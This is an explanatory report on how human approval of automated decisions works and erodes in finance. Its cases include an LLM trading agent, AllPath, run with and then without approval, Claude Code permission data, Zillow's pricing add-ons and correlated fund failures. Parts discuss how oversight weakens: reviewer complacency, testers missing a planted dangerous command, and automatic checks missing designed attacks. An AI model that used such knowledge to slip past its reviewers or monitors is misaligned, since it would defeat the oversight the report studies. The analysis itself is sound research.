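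This looks like an ideal case for human judgement. There was a clear reason to expect the support to affect defaults, and the models had no past example to learn from. The support was also public knowledge, so P(recognise) was close to one. Choosing the size of the correction was much harder, because staff had no precedent either. An economist who knew that a wage subsidy would end in September could not look up how many restaurants had failed when a previous one ended.

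Many large banks built up provisions in 2020 and released part of them in 2021, when the expected defaults had not arrived. Models left alone would probably have forecast far too many defaults while the support lasted, so in hindsight staff were right to overrule them. The provisions that banks then added for delayed defaults look too cautious. But a provision is an average over several possible futures, so a low number of defaults doesn't prove that it was too high.

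The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority both accepted that banks needed overlays, but pressed them to tie each one to a particular risk or group of borrowers, support it with evidence and say when they would remove it. They objected to a single broad addition on practical grounds. If a bank adds £6 million to the total because "conditions are uncertain", it has a cushion against losses but doesn't know whether hotels or hauliers are in trouble, so it cannot contact those borrowers early or lend less to them. Separate additions of £4 million for hotels and £2 million for hauliers can also be checked against what those borrowers do.

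The supervisors' reviews are better evidence of how carefully banks set their overlays than of how much the overlays improved loss forecasts. Managers may also have other reasons to adjust a provision, since it directly affects reported profit. If they raise an overlay in a good year and lower it in a bad one, they could be acting on their view of the borrowers or trying to smooth earnings.

### Traders who can switch off their robots

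In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately create new conditions and measure how people respond. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let students at two Australian universities trade by hand, launch simple trading robots, or do both. The robots followed fixed instructions, such as buying whenever someone offered to sell below a given price.

They traded an asset whose correct value everyone could calculate. For example, if an asset pays an average dividend of £1 in each of ten rounds and is then worthless, it is worth £4 on average with four rounds left. Anyone who pays £8 at that point is hoping to resell it for more. Markets of this kind still tend to produce bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the value and then collapses. The traders themselves cause this change in conditions, and a robot that someone launched during the climb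 may be the wrong one after the collapse.

In one version of the experiment, participants could stop or replace their robots at any time. In a second, they could not stop a robot after launching it, and in a third, they also paid a penalty if they didn't launch one soon enough. Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to bring prices closer to the correct value, because choosing one forces a trader to plan ahead. But bubbles were no smaller or rarer in any version than in markets with only manual trading. In the early rounds, sudden crashes and surges were more frequent and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

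Letting traders switch off their robots did not stabilise the market, which makes sense in hindsight. A trader in a bubble has no reason to switch off a robot that is making money, and when prices collapse she wants to protect herself rather than the market.

Participants who used robots earned about as much as others on average, but those who also traded by hand alongside their robots earned more. They may have corrected or supplemented their robots well, or better traders may have been more likely to do both, since participants chose for themselves how to trade. Dividends were the only new money in the market, so any trader who gained by stepping in at the right moment did so at other traders' expense, and average earnings could not rise even if everyone learned to do it.

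There were also only thirteen robot sessions and four manual ones. All four manual sessions were in 2017, while nine of the robot sessions were in 2022 and 2023, so the groups may have differed in more than their access to robots.

### AllPath, a trading agent with one overseer

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) contains the only detailed record of a person overseeing an AI trading agent, first with approval and then without it. Zhang built a personal trading agent and ran it from August 2026 on a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. A second account mirrored Zhang's own holdings but never sent orders.

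Each strategy in AllPath is a human-readable file containing the reason for the position and rules such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Ordinary software checks these rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without using a language model. Every night after the market closes, a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies. It can rewrite the reasons and rules, but it cannot give itself more authority to trade or turn off a strategy's monitoring. Before any change takes effect, automatic checks confirm that it respects those limits and that nobody has altered the file in the meantime.

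From 11 to 27 August, Zhang had to approve each change the nightly review proposed. From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, changes took effect once they passed the automatic checks.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | Two and a half weeks | Five weeks |
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Vetoed by Zhang | 2 | Not applicable |
| Blocked by automatic checks | 0 | 0 |
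| Time until decided or applied | Median 8.8 hours, range 11 minutes to 80.7 hours | About two minutes |

Both vetoes concerned shares in semiconductor companies, the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The strategies were set to buy after a fall in price, but prices had risen, so the rules could not trigger. The agent proposed buying some shares near the current price and, in one case, also raising the position limit. Zhang refused because he considered the semiconductor industry cyclical and expected prices to come back down.

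Zhang and the agent disagreed about whether conditions had changed. The agent's proposals made sense if the shares had settled at a higher level, and Zhang's refusal made sense if the rise was temporary. Both were consistent with the rules, so no automatic check could have decided between them. But the vetoes don't show that Zhang was right. Zhang published no returns and noted that seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge them. Zhang also wrote the explanation for the vetoes from memory, in September.

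One of the four approved changes fixed a real mistake. A strategy for Nvidia was supposed to stop buying when the position reached 12% of the portfolio. The rule gave the limit as 12, but the system recorded percentages as decimals, so it should have been 0.12. A position can never exceed 1 on that scale, so the limit had no effect. The agent found the error in its nightly review, and the person only confirmed the repair.

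Once the agent no longer needed approval, it added 19 new rules. Zhang removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after they were added (range 1 to 17). Four of the 11 were copies of one rule, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang deleted from all four on 8 September, so the 11 removals reflect at most eight separate judgements. Zhang never reversed any of the agent's many edits to existing rules. Zhang also warned that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

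Human review had moved from before a change to about a week after it. The software would have checked a new rule against market prices dozens of times in that week. Approval, by contrast, delayed good changes along with bad ones. A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Let b be the share of proposed changes that are bad, and suppose that a bad rule costs as much per day as a good one earns, and that the person eventually catches every bad one. Approval costs (1 − b) × 0.37 days of good rules, since 8.8 hours is 0.37 days. Later review costs b × 8 days of bad rules. The two are equal when:

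b = 0.37/(0.37 + 8) ≈ 4.4%

So approval would be the better arrangement if more than about one change in 23 was bad. Zhang vetoed two of six, but six proposals are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the proposals are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the veto rate is 4% to 78%. Approval would also be less suitable for faster decisions. If a change is useful only within the next hour, a person who takes nine hours to approve it has in effect rejected it. AllPath's stop-loss rules avoided this problem by selling shares without waiting for Zhang.

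Other proposals came through a chat channel, where Zhang talked to the agent, and these needed approval throughout. Of the 57 made in the second period, Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer proposals replaced the other three. The low rejection rate may only reflect that many of these changes began in conversations with Zhang. Twelve share orders also needed approval over the whole period, and Zhang rejected one.

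Several of the most serious problems were unrelated to market conditions. For days, all four live strategies were marked as drafts, so the software was not monitoring them and their stop-loss rules were inactive, yet every screen showed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system replied without an order number, and AllPath recorded the reply as a submitted order. Five single-use rules were used up on trades that never took place. Zhang found both faults by hand, the second by reading the trading journal. In both cases, the automatic checks had compared the records with one another but not with what had happened.

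The study has several limits, most of which Zhang states. Zhang was the only operator, and had also designed the system and was the paper's first author, so knew it far better than most overseers know theirs. The money was imaginary, so losses hurt less than real ones would, which could have made Zhang more relaxed or less prone to panic. The two periods came one after the other in different markets, so the change in policy was not the only difference between them. The study also included no severe stress. The system would have gone back to requiring approval if the account had fallen far enough from its peak, but it never did. Such a rule would bring a person in just when prices were moving fast, and nobody knows whether Zhang would have answered in 11 minutes or after the weekend.

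### When an override is worth having

In these cases, people improved results when they had a specific fact that was missing from the model's data or when the model had little data, and made results worse when they replaced a long record with an opinion. A change in conditions can put an overseer in either position. If energy bills double, a loan officer who has seen an applicant's new bill has information that is missing from a model trained on last year's data. A colleague who has only read that times are hard, and who declines every tenth application on a bad feeling, is likely to turn away many borrowers who would have repaid.

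The level at which someone intervenes also matters. A wage subsidy affects thousands of borrowers, and a loan officer can't see its effect from one file. It is probably better for someone who has studied the scheme to make one adjustment to the whole portfolio, or to one industry, than for loan officers to make thousands of separate guesses. That also fits the online forecasting experiments, in which people struggled to adjust their corrections from case to case. But a customer's private promise to pay concerns a single loan, and only the person who heard it can use it.

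The case for overrides is weaker in trading than in lending. The clearest gains came from suppliers who knew their customers and had a month to decide, whereas a trader in a liquid share mostly has the same prices and news that other traders and the algorithms use. Her best opportunities to override are probably in slow decisions, such as refusing a larger position limit because she doubts that a rally will last. Even for these, the only evidence so far is two vetoes on a paper account, and nobody has shown that either made money.

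## Why do firms reduce or remove human approval?

Human approval takes time and staff on every decision but helps only with the few that would otherwise have gone wrong. Managers can see reviewers' salaries and the business lost through delay, but the losses reviewers prevent don't appear in any accounts. A firm that wants to trade faster, grow or cut costs may therefore see even a useful check as waste.

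### The race to trade first

Suppose a dealer in London offers to sell a company's shares at £10.02. Share index futures in Chicago then jump, which means the shares are now worth about £10.05. Other firms that see the jump send orders to buy at £10.02, while the dealer sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the dealer avoids selling at the old price only if the cancellation arrives first.

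Traders call this latency arbitrage, and the profit goes to the fastest firm rather than the best informed. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) showed that the profit exists even if all firms see the news at the same instant and have equally fast equipment, because the exchange has to process one message first.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. The messages show who lost because they include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the races made up about 22% of trading volume. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A chess grandmaster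 takes 650 milliseconds to react, which is at least 65,000 times as long.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth had lost money a second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across share markets worldwide. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015.

Even a dealer with no interest in racing has a reason to remove human approval. If a person had to approve every price change, the dealer would always cancel outdated quotes too late and would have to charge everyone more to cover the losses. Slower firms can survive. Firms outside the six most active racers supplied about 58% of the liquidity that traders took in races. But even a slow firm in these data is almost certainly automated, and a person would be far slower.

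Nobody approves individual orders in fast electronic markets because trading happens too quickly. A few hours rarely matter when a firm introduces a new model, raises a position limit or buys a house, so speed does not explain why it would stop people from checking those decisions.

### Zillow's attempt to catch up

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. From 2018 to 2021 it also bought houses through a business called Zillow Offers. An algorithm forecast what a house would sell for in a few months, and Zillow made the owner a cash offer, did minor repairs and resold the house. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that Zillow aimed to make no more than 2% on a sale. More than 100 pricing analysts checked the algorithm's figures against recent sales of similar houses, which reduced the risk of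 overpaying but slowed purchases.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to its disclosure to investors (Michigan Public, 2021). It cut the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The segment that bought and sold houses lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow closed the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

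Zillow's chief financial officer also told analysts that the company had decided it needed to buy faster, according to The Real Deal's *Hubris vs. machines vs. humans* (2021).

Accounts of what happened to the analysts' checks come mostly from the press and a lawsuit. In early 2021, house prices were rising faster than the algorithm predicted. Fortune (2022) reported that Zillow made a record $52 million profit in the first quarter, but the low forecasts also led to low offers, and Zillow was missing its purchase target. People who spoke to Parker and Putzier said managers also worried about falling behind a rival, Opendoor, and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up.

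Zillow's software then began adding up to 7% to the prices analysts had recommended. Analysts could still examine a house and conclude it was worth less, but the software raised the offer afterwards. Some employees objected and were told the model was working as intended.

Shareholders later sued Zillow, claiming that it had misled them about its pricing. According to the summary of their complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), they alleged that Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% between early summer and August 2021. They also alleged that, in some markets, Zillow had introduced a type of initial offer that no pricing expert reviewed. The court had to treat these claims as true when it decided whether the case could continue, so its ruling doesn't prove them.

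In September 2025, an appeal court let the case proceed as a class action (ruling in the appendix to Zillow Group's Supreme Court petition, 2026). Zillow had argued that it did not reveal its use of manual price add-ons until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. This suggests the two sides now disagree more about what the add-ons did than about whether they existed.

An add-on to an offer could turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Zillow expects to make $8,000, or 2%, if it buys a house for $400,000. A 7% add-on raises the offer by $28,000, so Zillow now expects to lose $20,000. To break even, it would have to sell the house for about $20,000 more than forecast, or 5% of the original offer.

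That was reasonable in the spring, because prices had been higher than forecast. Managers were using the add-on to correct an algorithm that had fallen behind events, much as banks did in 2020 with overlays on their loan-loss models. But when price growth slowed in the summer, the add-on pushed offers in the wrong direction. Analysts who compared each house with recent sales might have noticed the overpayment early, but their lower figures no longer set the price. Managers had overruled both the algorithm and the analysts with a single decision that applied to thousands of houses.

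The add-ons may explain much of the loss. By the autumn, Barton expected to sell houses at a loss of 5% to 7%, compared with an average profit of almost 6% in the second quarter, a change of 11 to 13 percentage points. If offers rose by 4% to 8%, as alleged in the complaint, the increase accounts for roughly a third to three-quarters of that change. Slower price growth and renovation delays could account for the rest.

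It is less clear that listening to the analysts would have prevented the loss. They relied on recent sales, which also overstate what a house will fetch when the market weakens. Former employees also have reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Some of their figures are hard to reconcile with the company's. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) repeats an employee's claim that Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer. Barton told shareholders that Zillow bought only 10% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer and eventually sold. The employee worked in southern California and may have been describing one region during a busy period.

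A commentary on the technology news site GeekWire, *How homeowners defeated Zillow's AI, ultimately leading to Zillow Offers' demise*, blames the sellers' advantage instead. If an algorithm values half of houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, its average error is zero, but owners of undervalued houses turn down the offer, so the company mostly buys overvalued ones. This is a good reason to have a person look at each house. But sellers had the same advantage in the profitable spring, so it can't explain the sudden reversal by itself.

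Zillow's competitors faced the same market and made different choices. Orchard, which lends against a customer's existing home and manages its sale, called in people when there were too few comparable properties. Opendoor and Offerpad stayed in business, although both reported a net loss for the quarter in which Zillow's results collapsed. In Phoenix, competitors had begun to reduce purchases and prices by September, when Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median house price. Part of that gap could be because Zillow bought more expensive houses, not because it overpaid.

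### Pay and weak internal control

Approval can also fail when an employee bypasses it. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, trades largely on the output of statistical models. According to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, the firm's staff knew by March 2019 of weaknesses in some models that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee changed more than a dozen models without authorisation, leading Two Sigma to make investment decisions it would not otherwise have made. The SEC's January 2025 order dates the changes to between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

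People may avoid approval because of how they are paid. A researcher whose bonus depends on how well his models appear to perform gains from a change that makes them look better, while clients bear most of the risk. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher with fraud, alleging that he had manipulated models to increase his pay. The SEC's settlement with the firm concerned its controls and supervision.

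The SEC doesn't explain in its findings why the firm waited more than four years. One possible reason is that restricting who can edit live models slows down every honest researcher, while the benefit is invisible until someone abuses the access. The case involved no change in market conditions, but when conditions do change, an overseer who believes the approved version of a model is running may blame the market for losses caused by an unapproved edit.

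Other controls weaken through small steps that each seem sensible. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, calls this governance drift. For example, a firm widens a limit to reduce human overrides and never tightens it again. Citigroup is a better example of this than the article's own, Two Sigma, because Citigroup raised a price threshold in March 2020 and then didn't review it, whereas Two Sigma left a known weakness unfixed.

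### Why a better AI weakens the check

A reviewer has less reason to work hard as the system she reviews improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of a firm deciding whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices follow the firm's goals more closely than the person's do. The person can find out which option is best only if she makes an effort, and she has more reason to make that effort if the decision is hers.

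If the firm needs the person's effort, it may do better to let her make the final decision, even though she will sometimes choose what suits her rather than what suits the firm. It may even prefer a less reliable AI, because a very good one would give her little reason to investigate. If the AI is good enough without her effort, the AI should decide.

A much simpler calculation shows how the reviewer's effort falls. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer's own check finds the right answer with probability e, which rises with her effort. The check only makes a difference when the AI is wrong, so assume that she matches her effort to how often that happens and e = 1 − a. Together they are right with probability:

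a + (1 − a) × e

| AI's accuracy | Chance that the reviewer corrects an error | Accuracy together | Accuracy together if the AI's accuracy falls to 50% and she doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 79% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 55% |

The reviewer adds 25 percentage points of accuracy with the weakest AI but only one with the strongest, so a manager can reasonably ask why the firm is paying her. Removing her would reduce accuracy only slightly on an ordinary day. Even after conditions changed, she wouldn't help much unless the firm told her about the change or gave her another reason to look closely.

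The best data on how people give up approval come from software development. The AI developer Anthropic collected them from users of its own product, Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes and runs computer code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action, but users could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Some of that difference may arise because new users haven't found the setting yet.

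Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the tool and intervening when needed, rather than giving up oversight. An interruption can come after the action has taken effect, though. That is often acceptable for code that the user can restore, but a firm can't cancel a completed trade so easily.

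Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept manual approval approved 97% of requests to carry out an action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't show by itself that people had stopped reading the requests, since most of them are probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after at least 50 other requests. This decline fits the way people become less responsive to alerts when almost all of them are false alarms. However, the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a developer using her own files or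 a trader using the firm's money.

### Do firms that keep approval lose to those that don't?

Some AI researchers argue that competition will remove human approval even if most managers would prefer to keep it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical economy in which companies gradually automate their management. The more automated companies make deals faster, win business from companies that wait for people, and eventually trade mostly with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that as AI does more of the work, companies and governments depend less on people and have less reason to serve them, and any that hold back from using AI fall behind. Both works are arguments about a possible future, and neither measures what happens to financial firms that keep human approval.

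The latency race supports the argument that competition pushes firms to drop human approval, because a dealer who approved every price by hand would lose money to faster firms. Zillow's case supports it only in part. Zillow weakened its checks because it feared a competitor, but it then left the market while Opendoor survived. Knight Capital also merged with a rival the year after its costly software failure. Big losses can therefore remove careless firms as well as cautious ones.

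But those losses may come too late to protect the cautious firms. Suppose a firm without human approval earns an extra £1 million a year but has a 5% chance each year of losing £40 million. Such failures cost it an average of £2 million a year, twice what it gains. Yet 77% of such firms would get through five years without a failure. In that time they would look better run than the cautious firms and could take many of their customers.

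Liability adds to the cost of a failure. Two Sigma's penalties and repayments came to $255 million, and Citigroup's fines for its mistaken order were larger than its trading loss. Such costs give managers a reason to keep control of their systems, but not necessarily to have a person approve each decision, since a firm can also reduce its risk with hard limits and automatic checks.

Exchanges can reduce the advantage of speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. If futures prices jump during the interval, firms that want a dealer's outdated offer have to compete on price, so arriving a microsecond earlier gives them no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

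A speed bump, a smaller change, delays incoming orders by a fixed time. Some versions delay only orders that would trade against an existing price, which gives the dealer a moment to cancel. Both reforms would reduce the reward for being fastest, but neither would bring back human approval, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to read an order. People can take part in setting a price only if the interval lasts minutes, as it can in the opening auctions of the New York Stock Exchange.

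Outside the fastest markets, competitive pressure seems weaker so far. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record differing opinions among members from banks, technology companies and universities. One suggested that firms were investing quickly because they saw an advantage in being first. Others doubted that this matters as much in finance as in technology, arguing that access to good data and control over it count for more than speed of adoption. These opinions don't represent the Bank's view. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other large firms have reportedly banned AI from deciding trades, which also suggests that a firm can refuse to let AI decide trades without quickly losing its business, though trading agents are still new.

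Members of the consortium also thought that firms would find it harder to keep a human in the loop as they moved AI agents from back-office work to dealing with markets. They expected some firms to move from today's low-risk uses to riskier ones with higher returns. Smaller firms may find this harder to manage because they have to adopt AI quickly while still learning to oversee it.

### When removing approval is right

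Human approval is worth keeping only if reviewers catch enough mistakes that other checks miss to justify the delay. By that standard, Anthropic has a reasonable case for its decision in August 2026 to replace manual approval with an automatic check as the default for many Claude Code users. In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and people refused only six of those. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, and users would still have had to answer every request.

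Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A language model, rather than a person, graded the harm. Both sets of results come from Anthropic, which was defending a change to its own product.

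The evidence from finance is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. An algorithm outperformed human underwriters in the car-lending experiment, and approvals were slow in AllPath.

None of these comparisons tested a change in conditions. The dangerous commands were obvious enough for an automatic check to learn to recognise, and such a check can also encounter unfamiliar cases. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks on Anthropic's check, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A firm that replaces its reviewers with an automatic check therefore still has to find out what the check misses.

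Whether to remove reviewers also depends on how well they would do in the rare year when conditions change. Suppose a team of reviewers costs £200,000 a year and prevents £50,000 of losses in an ordinary year. One year in ten, conditions change and the system's decisions lose £3 million. If the reviewers would certainly prevent that loss, they save the firm an average of:

0.9 × £50,000 + 0.1 × £3,000,000 = £345,000 a year

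The firm should keep the reviewers, although in nine years out of ten they appear to waste £150,000. But if each of the three steps has only a 70% chance of success, the reviewers prevent the large loss about 34% of the time and save an average of about £148,000 a year. The firm would then be right to remove them, unless it could make them more effective. The firm can't tell which case it is in from records of ordinary years, but it could learn more by testing reviewers on simulated changes in conditions.

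A firm can stop approving individual actions but keep approval for larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may have read plans more carefully, or plans may have needed more correction. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A trading firm could similarly let its system place orders without approval while requiring a person to approve any new version of the model or increase in its position limit.

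## How do separate automated systems come to fail together?

A firm can test its own trading or lending system and decide how much human checking it needs, but it can't control how many other firms' systems fail on the same day. If failures are independent, healthy firms can take over a failing firm's business and buy the assets it must sell, but too few healthy firms may be left to do this if many systems fail at once.

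### Why adding systems doesn't help

Suppose N systems each have a probability p of failing on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. The average share of systems that fail is p in either case, but the variance of that share is:

Variance = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With 100 systems and p = 5%, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points if failures are independent and about 12 if ρ = 0.3. Adding systems shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so even a million systems with ρ = 0.3 would have a standard deviation of almost 12 points. By this measure, having 100 such systems reduces risk no more than having three or four independent ones.

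The correlation can also be invisible most of the time. Suppose that on 49 days out of 50, each system fails independently with a probability of 3.3%, and on the fiftieth day the probability is 90%. Overall, p is still 5% and ρ is about 0.3. An analyst with records only from ordinary days would find a low failure rate and no correlation. On the fiftieth day, about 90 of the 100 systems fail. If the systems always failed independently with a probability of 5%, the odds against 20 or more failing on one day would be about ten million to one.

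The same applies to several safeguards inside one firm, such as the two Citigroup checks that missing price data undermined in 2022. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about layered protections against harmful AI systems.

### Four routes to correlation

Firms' losses can become correlated simply because they hold the same positions. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, imagine several large funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against shares with even ones. The strategy is meaningless, but if one fund has to close its positions quickly, the odd shares fall, the even ones rise and all the other funds lose money, even if their software is completely different and free of faults.

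Similar risk limits can force firms to sell at the same time. Suppose a fund allows itself a typical daily gain or loss of £1 million and holds £100 million of an asset that moves by 1% a day. If the asset starts to move by 2% a day, the fund has to sell half, even if its manager thinks the price is already too low. Every other fund with a similar limit has to do the same.

Firms that use the same models and data tend to make the same mistakes. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers and their mistakes are independent, all five will turn down only one good borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model, they will all turn down the same one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this outcome homogenization.

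Shared infrastructure, such as an exchange, a cloud provider or a price feed, can also connect firms that have nothing else in common. A wrong price from one supplier can trigger alarms at every firm that uses its feed.

### A forced-selling loop

Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same shares, bought with £20 million of their own money and £80 million of loans. Their lenders limit each fund's holdings to five times its own money. Selling £100 million of the shares lowers the price by 1%.

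Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. Each fund's shares are now worth £98 million and its own money has shrunk to £18 million. It is therefore allowed to hold only £90 million of shares and has to sell £8 million. Together the ten funds sell £80 million, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. That makes them sell a further £29 million, and so on. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 3.2%.

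The strength of the loop depends on how much new forced selling each pound of forced selling causes:

λ = (leverage − 1) × total holdings × price impact per pound sold

Here λ = 4 × £1 billion × 1%/£100 million = 0.4, so each pound of selling causes up to 40p more. With twenty funds, λ would be 0.8 and the price would fall by almost 7%. The same would happen with ten funds if nervous buyers withdrew and each sale moved the price twice as far. If λ is above 1, each round of selling is larger than the last until the funds have sold enough to weaken the loop.

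Every fund in this example follows a sensible rule and all the software works. A manager who sees only her own fund can't tell how much of the fall came from bad news and how much from other funds like hers.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost large amounts of money. They used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so their managers expected them to be safe from movements in the whole market. The following week, the press reported that the funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

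Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. Before trading costs, it earned 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money was invested in the same opportunities. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, the strategy would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital.

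The table shows the simulated results with positions worth eight times capital.

| Day | Simulated fund | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.0% | +2.4% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% | 0.0% |

Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds sold off their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. These sales hurt other funds with similar positions, which then cut those positions and caused further losses. Such overlap was likely because the funds' models had learned from the same historical data and many managers used the same few commercial risk models. The fast recovery fits this explanation, since a lasting change in the value of the shares would not have reversed in a day.

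Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up to *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used about 805 million trades to determine more precisely when the selling occurred. They found signs that funds had been reducing similar positions since July. A brief wave of selling began at 10:45 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m. Their model implies that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. A manager who tracked trading costs might therefore have noticed that the market was becoming fragile, but not been able to tell when it would break down. Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which had also suffered losses, doubted that there had been any obvious early warning.

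Many managers cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday. The cost of doing so depended on the timing. These figures add up the simulated daily returns and leave out the cost of selling:

| What the manager did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept all positions | −1.7% |
| Halved them before Thursday's trading | −7.8% |
| Closed them all before Thursday's trading | −14.0% |
| Closed them all after Thursday's trading | −25.4% |

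Managers who sold locked in their losses and missed some or all of Friday's recovery. Some had to sell. A fund that starts with positions worth eight times its capital and loses a quarter of that capital has positions worth almost eleven times what is left, and its lenders may demand that it reduce them. Khandani and Lo can't tell how many managers chose to sell and how many had to.

Selling was still a reasonable decision on Wednesday evening. Nobody knew that prices would recover, and two more days like Thursday would have brought the loss to almost half the fund's capital. The rising share index was a clue that the trouble came from the strategy, but it didn't show how much more selling was to come.

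In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved might not have been fully aware of the wider situation. Their own explanation remains tentative because it relies on simulated strategies.

The correlation between strategies can also change over time. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost heavily in bond markets, but the simulated share strategy was hardly affected. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007, more firms held both kinds of investment, more money followed similar share strategies, and funds borrowed more. Managers might all have been safer if they had agreed to borrow less, but any one of them could have earned more by breaking the agreement.

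### Automatic deleveraging on 10 October 2025

Forced selling is easier to study on crypto exchanges because some of them publish every trade. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows a coin's price and never expires. A trader can deposit $1,000 and buy $10,000 worth. A 10% fall would wipe out her deposit, so the exchange's software might close, or liquidate, the position after a 9% fall without anyone's approval. If the price has fallen 12% by the time the software sells, her account is $200 short.

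An exchange can cover small shortfalls from an insurance fund. If that isn't enough, it may use automatic deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders on the winning side and uses some of their profits to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains that most exchanges choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by her leverage. According to Cointelegraph, the exchange Hyperliquid first tries to sell a failing position on the open market, then passes it to a backstop pool of money, and uses automatic deleveraging only if both fail.

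On 10 October 2025, an announcement of US tariffs on Chinese imports set off a crash. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Chitra found that Hyperliquid alone used automatic deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at $2.05 billion and describes a burst between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

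Traders had little chance to step in. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that exchanges can liquidate positions before their owners react, and that frozen screens prevented some people from managing their risk.

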